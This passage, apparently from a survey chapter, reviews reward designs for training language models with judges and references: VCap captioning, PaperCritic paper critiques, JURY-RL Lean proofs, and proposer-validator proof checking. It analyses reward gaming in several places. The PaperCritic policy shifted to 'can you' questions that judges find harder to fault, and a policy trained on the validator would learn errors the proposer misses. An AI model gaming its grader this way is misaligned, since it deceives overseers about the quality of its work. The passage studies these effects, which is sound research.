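A judge can also use a reference to find possible mistakes without treating it as the correct answer. *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses references this way to train a model that describes images. The judge sees the image, a reference caption and the model's caption. It lists facts that appear only in the reference as possible omissions, and claims that contradict the reference as possible errors. It then checks each one against the image and counts it only if the image confirms the problem, so the image overrides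 the reference when the two conflict.

The judge gives scores from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and writing, which make up 50%, 40% and 10% of the reward. These rules don't penalize a true detail that the reference lacks. The judge of news summaries described earlier, by contrast, flagged true sentences because the reference didn't contain them.

Lu and colleagues use a simplified model to argue that even a poor reference can guide a policy past it. Suppose an image contains N facts, of which the reference mentions m. The policy's caption has c correct facts and e errors. If the reference's facts are a random selection, the chance that the caption covers all of them is

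c/N × (c − 1)/(N − 1) × …, with m factors

An error counts as caught if it concerns one of the facts that the reference mentions. The chance that no error is caught is

(N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × …, with e factors

If an image contains 10 facts and the reference mentions 2 of them, a caption with 5 correct facts has a 5/10 × 4/9 = 22% chance of covering both. A single error has an 8/10 = 80% chance of going undetected. The table compares this reference with one that mentions 4 facts.

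| The policy's caption | Reference with 2 facts | Reference with 4 facts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 correct facts: chance of covering the reference | 22% | 2% |
| 8 correct facts: chance of covering the reference | 62% | 33% |
| 10 correct facts: chance of covering the reference | 100% | 100% |
| 3 errors: chance that none is caught | 47% | 17% |
| 1 error: chance that it isn't caught | 80% | 60% |
| No errors | 100% | 100% |

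With either reference, the best caption contains all 10 facts and no errors. The policy has no information about which facts the reference mentions, so the safest caption states every fact correctly. A fuller reference increases the penalty for falling short of this. Lu and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reference affects how fast the policy learns but not what it eventually learns.

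### Does a weak reference only slow learning?

That conclusion depends on the reference being a random selection of facts, but a caption written by a model tends to leave out whatever the model overlooks. If 2 of the 10 facts never appear in any reference, a caption with the other 8 always covers the reference, so adding the last 2 earns nothing, and errors about them go uncaught. The actual prompt lets the judge check the caption against the image for omissions and errors, but then the reward depends on what the judge notices.

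The formulas also assume that the check against the image is always right, but in practice a model does the checking. When Lu and colleagues compared its reward with human rankings of captions written by five models, the two agreed on 61.1% of pairs on average. They compare this with 50% for random choice, which is generous to the reward because they counted ties as agreement.

The training results are still impressive. Lu and colleagues first trained Qwen3-VL-8B using captions it had written before training as the references. They then had the trained model write new references and used those to train the original model again. The table shows average scores on two captioning benchmarks.

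| Captioning model | CapMAS | DecapBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B before training | 77.9 | 69.2 |
| Trained, judge sees the image but no reference | 77.7 | 69.5 |
| Trained, judge sees the reference but no image | 81.0 | 71.7 |
| Trained, judge sees both | 81.5 | 73.3 |
| Trained, judge sees both, with the new references | 83.5 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.4 | 73.2 |

The policy's captions were clearly better than its reference captions. When the researchers instead trained the original model to imitate the best of eight of its own captions, as scored by the same judge, its scores fell slightly, so such imitation doesn't explain the improvement.

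The judge produced almost no improvement when given only the image, so it evidently needed the reference to find the points worth checking. With the reference alone, it produced most of the improvement on CapMAS and more than half on DecapBench. The judge's ability to overrule the reference therefore contributed less than the design suggests. The first formula's pressure to mention more applies even when the judge has no image.

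The new references led to better captions, which Lu and colleagues take as support for their theory. But both policies trained for only one pass through the images. If better references only speed up learning, the first policy would eventually catch up. The researchers would have to train both for much longer to find out.

People also preferred the trained policy's captions. On 500 images, the policy had the best average rank of five models, at 2.27, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2.81 and GPT-5.4 at 3.58. Its captions averaged 1,511 words, compared with 372 for GPT-5.4's, which helps explain why the policy omitted less. People confirmed 494 errors in its captions and 996 in GPT-5.4's. However, they saw only errors that another model had proposed, so the counts exclude any that model missed.

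In this design, the policy is no longer limited to what the reference author described. But the reward guides the policy only on details that the judge can see in the image and that the references draw attention to.

### Credit for good points the reference lacks

An image can often settle a disputed fact, but assessing a criticism of a research paper takes more judgment. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) train a model with four billion parameters to find weaknesses in AI papers. The reference lists contain only criticisms by human reviewers and GPT-5.2 that GPT-5.4 considered sound and important. No such list is complete, so an unlisted criticism may be as good as a listed one.

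One version of the reward scores each criticism separately:

- 1 if it is sound and important and matches a reference point that the review hasn't yet covered
- 0.1 if it is sound and important but matches no reference point
- −0.25 if it is sound but minor
- −1 if it is unsound or repeats an earlier point

Giving only small credit for new points limits the damage a lenient judge can do. Suppose the judge accepts an unmatched criticism as sound and important with probability p and otherwise calls it unsound. The expected score is 0.1p − (1 − p), which is positive only if p exceeds about 91%. With full credit, p would only need to exceed 50%. But the small credit also means that a correct new criticism is worth only a tenth as much as one that matches the reference.

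This version did worse than the researchers' main reward, which scores the whole review by combining precision and recall. Precision is the share of the review's points that are sound and important, and recall is the share of reference points that the review covers. A new point counts fully towards precision but adds nothing to recall. The table shows the results on 100 other papers, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were calculated for each paper and then averaged.

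| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| Point-by-point scores from −1 to 1 | 42.3 | 42.8 | 37.1 |
| Main reward, but only points that match a reference count as good | 22.3 | 47.5 | 25.7 |
| Main reward with a weak judge of soundness | 20.4 | 33.6 | 19.7 |
| Main reward without a judge of soundness | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |

The gap between 45.1 and 37.1 doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit, because the policy in the point-by-point version also wrote its criticisms one at a time. The third row is more informative. When training rewarded only matching points, which is close to strict grading, F1 fell to 25.7 and the policy even covered slightly fewer of the reference points. Part of the drop in precision is to be expected, because the test rewards sound new points, which this training did not reward.

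Tolerance did worse than strict matching when the judge was weak at assessing soundness. That judge was an untrained Qwen3-4B, whose soundness scores had a correlation of −0.06 with GPT-5.4's. For their main judge, Ryu and colleagues trained another copy of the same model to imitate GPT-5.4, which raised the correlation to 0.41. F1 was 19.7 with the untrained judge, 45.1 with the trained judge, and between the two with strict matching. This is some of the clearest evidence that the value of tolerance depends on the judge.

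GPT-5.4 trained the judge and also graded the results, so the policy might have learned to write what GPT-5.4 in particular scores highly. But F1 was almost the same, at 44.4, when Gemini 3.8 Flash was the grader. Seven experts compared the policy's reviews with those of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one paper each, and five preferred the policy's.

The policy's style did change in a suspicious way. After reinforcement learning, 72% of its criticisms contained the phrase "can you", as in a request for more evidence, up from none before. These criticisms were 15.5 percentage points more likely than the others to count as sound. They were also somewhat more likely to match a reference, so they had some substance. But a question contains fewer claims than an assertion, so it is harder for a judge to call wrong.

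### Letting a proof decide

In mathematics, a developer can leave the final decision to a program whose result doesn't depend on how persuasive an answer is. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The model being trained answers each problem eight times, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. Language models then try to write a Lean proof that the candidate is correct. If they succeed, every answer that matches the candidate scores 1 and the others score 0.

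A failed proof attempt doesn't show that the candidate is wrong, because the proof may have been too hard to find. In that case, the reward slightly penalises the most common answer and favours the second most common. In the researchers' worked example, four responses agree on one answer, three give a second and one gives a third. The four score −0.03 each, the three score 0.11 each and the last scores −0.23. The policy can therefore still earn a small reward for an unchecked answer.

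This fallback did better than the alternatives. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.9% across nine benchmarks with the fallback, 43.2% when Chen and colleagues gave no reward after a failed proof, and 34.2% when they rewarded the majority answer anyway. Training on the true answers also gave 43.9%, while training with a language model as the judge gave 41.6%. With two smaller policies, the proof-based reward came within 0.4 points of the reward based on true answers.

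Lean checks the proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. One language model translates the problem and the candidate answer into Lean, another compares the translation with the original, and a third writes the proof. If the second model misses a mistranslation, Lean may confirm a valid proof of the wrong statement.

On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers this Lean proof process accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% for the language model judge. The Lean process accepted 88.0% of all correct answers, and the judge accepted 96.1%. If both graded the same answers, these figures imply that for every 100 correct answers in the set, the Lean process accepted about 16 wrong ones, roughly half the judge's 31.

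The process is also slower. Early in training, it added about 200 seconds to a training step that otherwise took 100, while the judge added 80. The extra time shrinks later because the system stores its verdicts and reuses them for repeated answers.

This design can reward an answer that no reference contains and that the judge couldn't have found unaided. But it checks only the most common answer, so it rarely rewards a better answer that is uncommon. In the coin example, five of the eight answers halve the pile. If the formal problem asks only for a procedure that always works, a proof would confirm halving, and the better two-weighing procedure would score 0. Voting also requires short answers that a program can compare, and the problem must have a precise formal statement.

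### Checking one proposed error at a time

Proofs in ordinary language are harder to verify, and a judge that reads a whole solution may miss a small gap. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) divide the work between two models. The proposer searches for possible errors in the full solution, then in its halves, quarters and smaller parts. The validator receives one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system rejects the solution if the validator is confident enough about at least one such error.

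In the flawed coin procedure, the proposer might point to the phrase "the remaining coin". The validator then only has to count the remaining coins, which is easier than finding the error in a confidently worded argument.

The system is meant to spare human experts from reading invalid solutions. Valid solutions to hard research problems are rare, so Nie and colleagues limit the false-reject rate, for example to 5%, and then try to reject as many invalid solutions as possible. The next table shows the share of invalid solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected at that limit on three sets of mathematics problems. The baseline collects several verdicts from the model on the whole solution and counts the votes.

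| Method | Putnam100 | H2V | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting on the whole solution | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| Proposer and validator | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| Proposer and trained validator | 90% | 83% | 62% |

Compared with voting, the method reduced the number of invalid solutions that reached human reviewers by 46% on average, and by 57% with the trained validator. On the research-level problems in FirstProof-Eval, 38% of the invalid solutions still reached reviewers. The researchers chose the confidence thresholds using solutions whose validity was already known, so a developer would need some of these to set them.

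The method still uses reference answers, but only to train the validator. For each wrong solution in the training data, a copy of the validator that could see the reference answer judged each proposed error five times. An error counted as serious if it was judged serious at least three times. The trained validator then worked without references, so it had no basis for rejecting a valid solution that took a different route from the reference.

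The system has also been useful in research. It found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. It also helped settle three open conjectures connected with the Langlands programme, a major area of modern mathematics, by checking the work of an AI system that solves mathematics problems. Experts confirmed the proofs.

These successes involve solutions that nobody had optimised against the proposer and validator. The system accepts a solution when it finds no serious error, so a policy trained on its verdicts would be rewarded for errors the proposer overlooks and would learn to make them. When the researchers use the system themselves, a human expert reads whatever passes, so the final limit is the expert's competence and time.

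### How the designs compare

| Design | Can it accept an answer better than the reference? | Can it accept an answer the judge couldn't produce? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit-first grading | Yes, because it uses no outside reference | No, if it requires an exact match | Short answers, and a judge that can solve the questions |
| *VCap* | Yes, if the image supports it | Yes, as long as the judge can verify the details in the image | An image to check against, and references that raise most of the important facts |
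| *PaperCritic* | Yes, new points can earn credit | Yes, as long as the judge can tell that the points are sound | A competent judge of soundness, and a good list of known points |
| *JURY-RL* | Yes, if it is the policy's most common answer | Yes, if the models can translate the problem and prove the answer | Problems with a formal statement and short answers |
| Proposed errors with a validator | Yes, by any valid route | Yes, but errors it can't find or confirm also pass | Solutions of known validity to set the threshold, and experts to review what passes |
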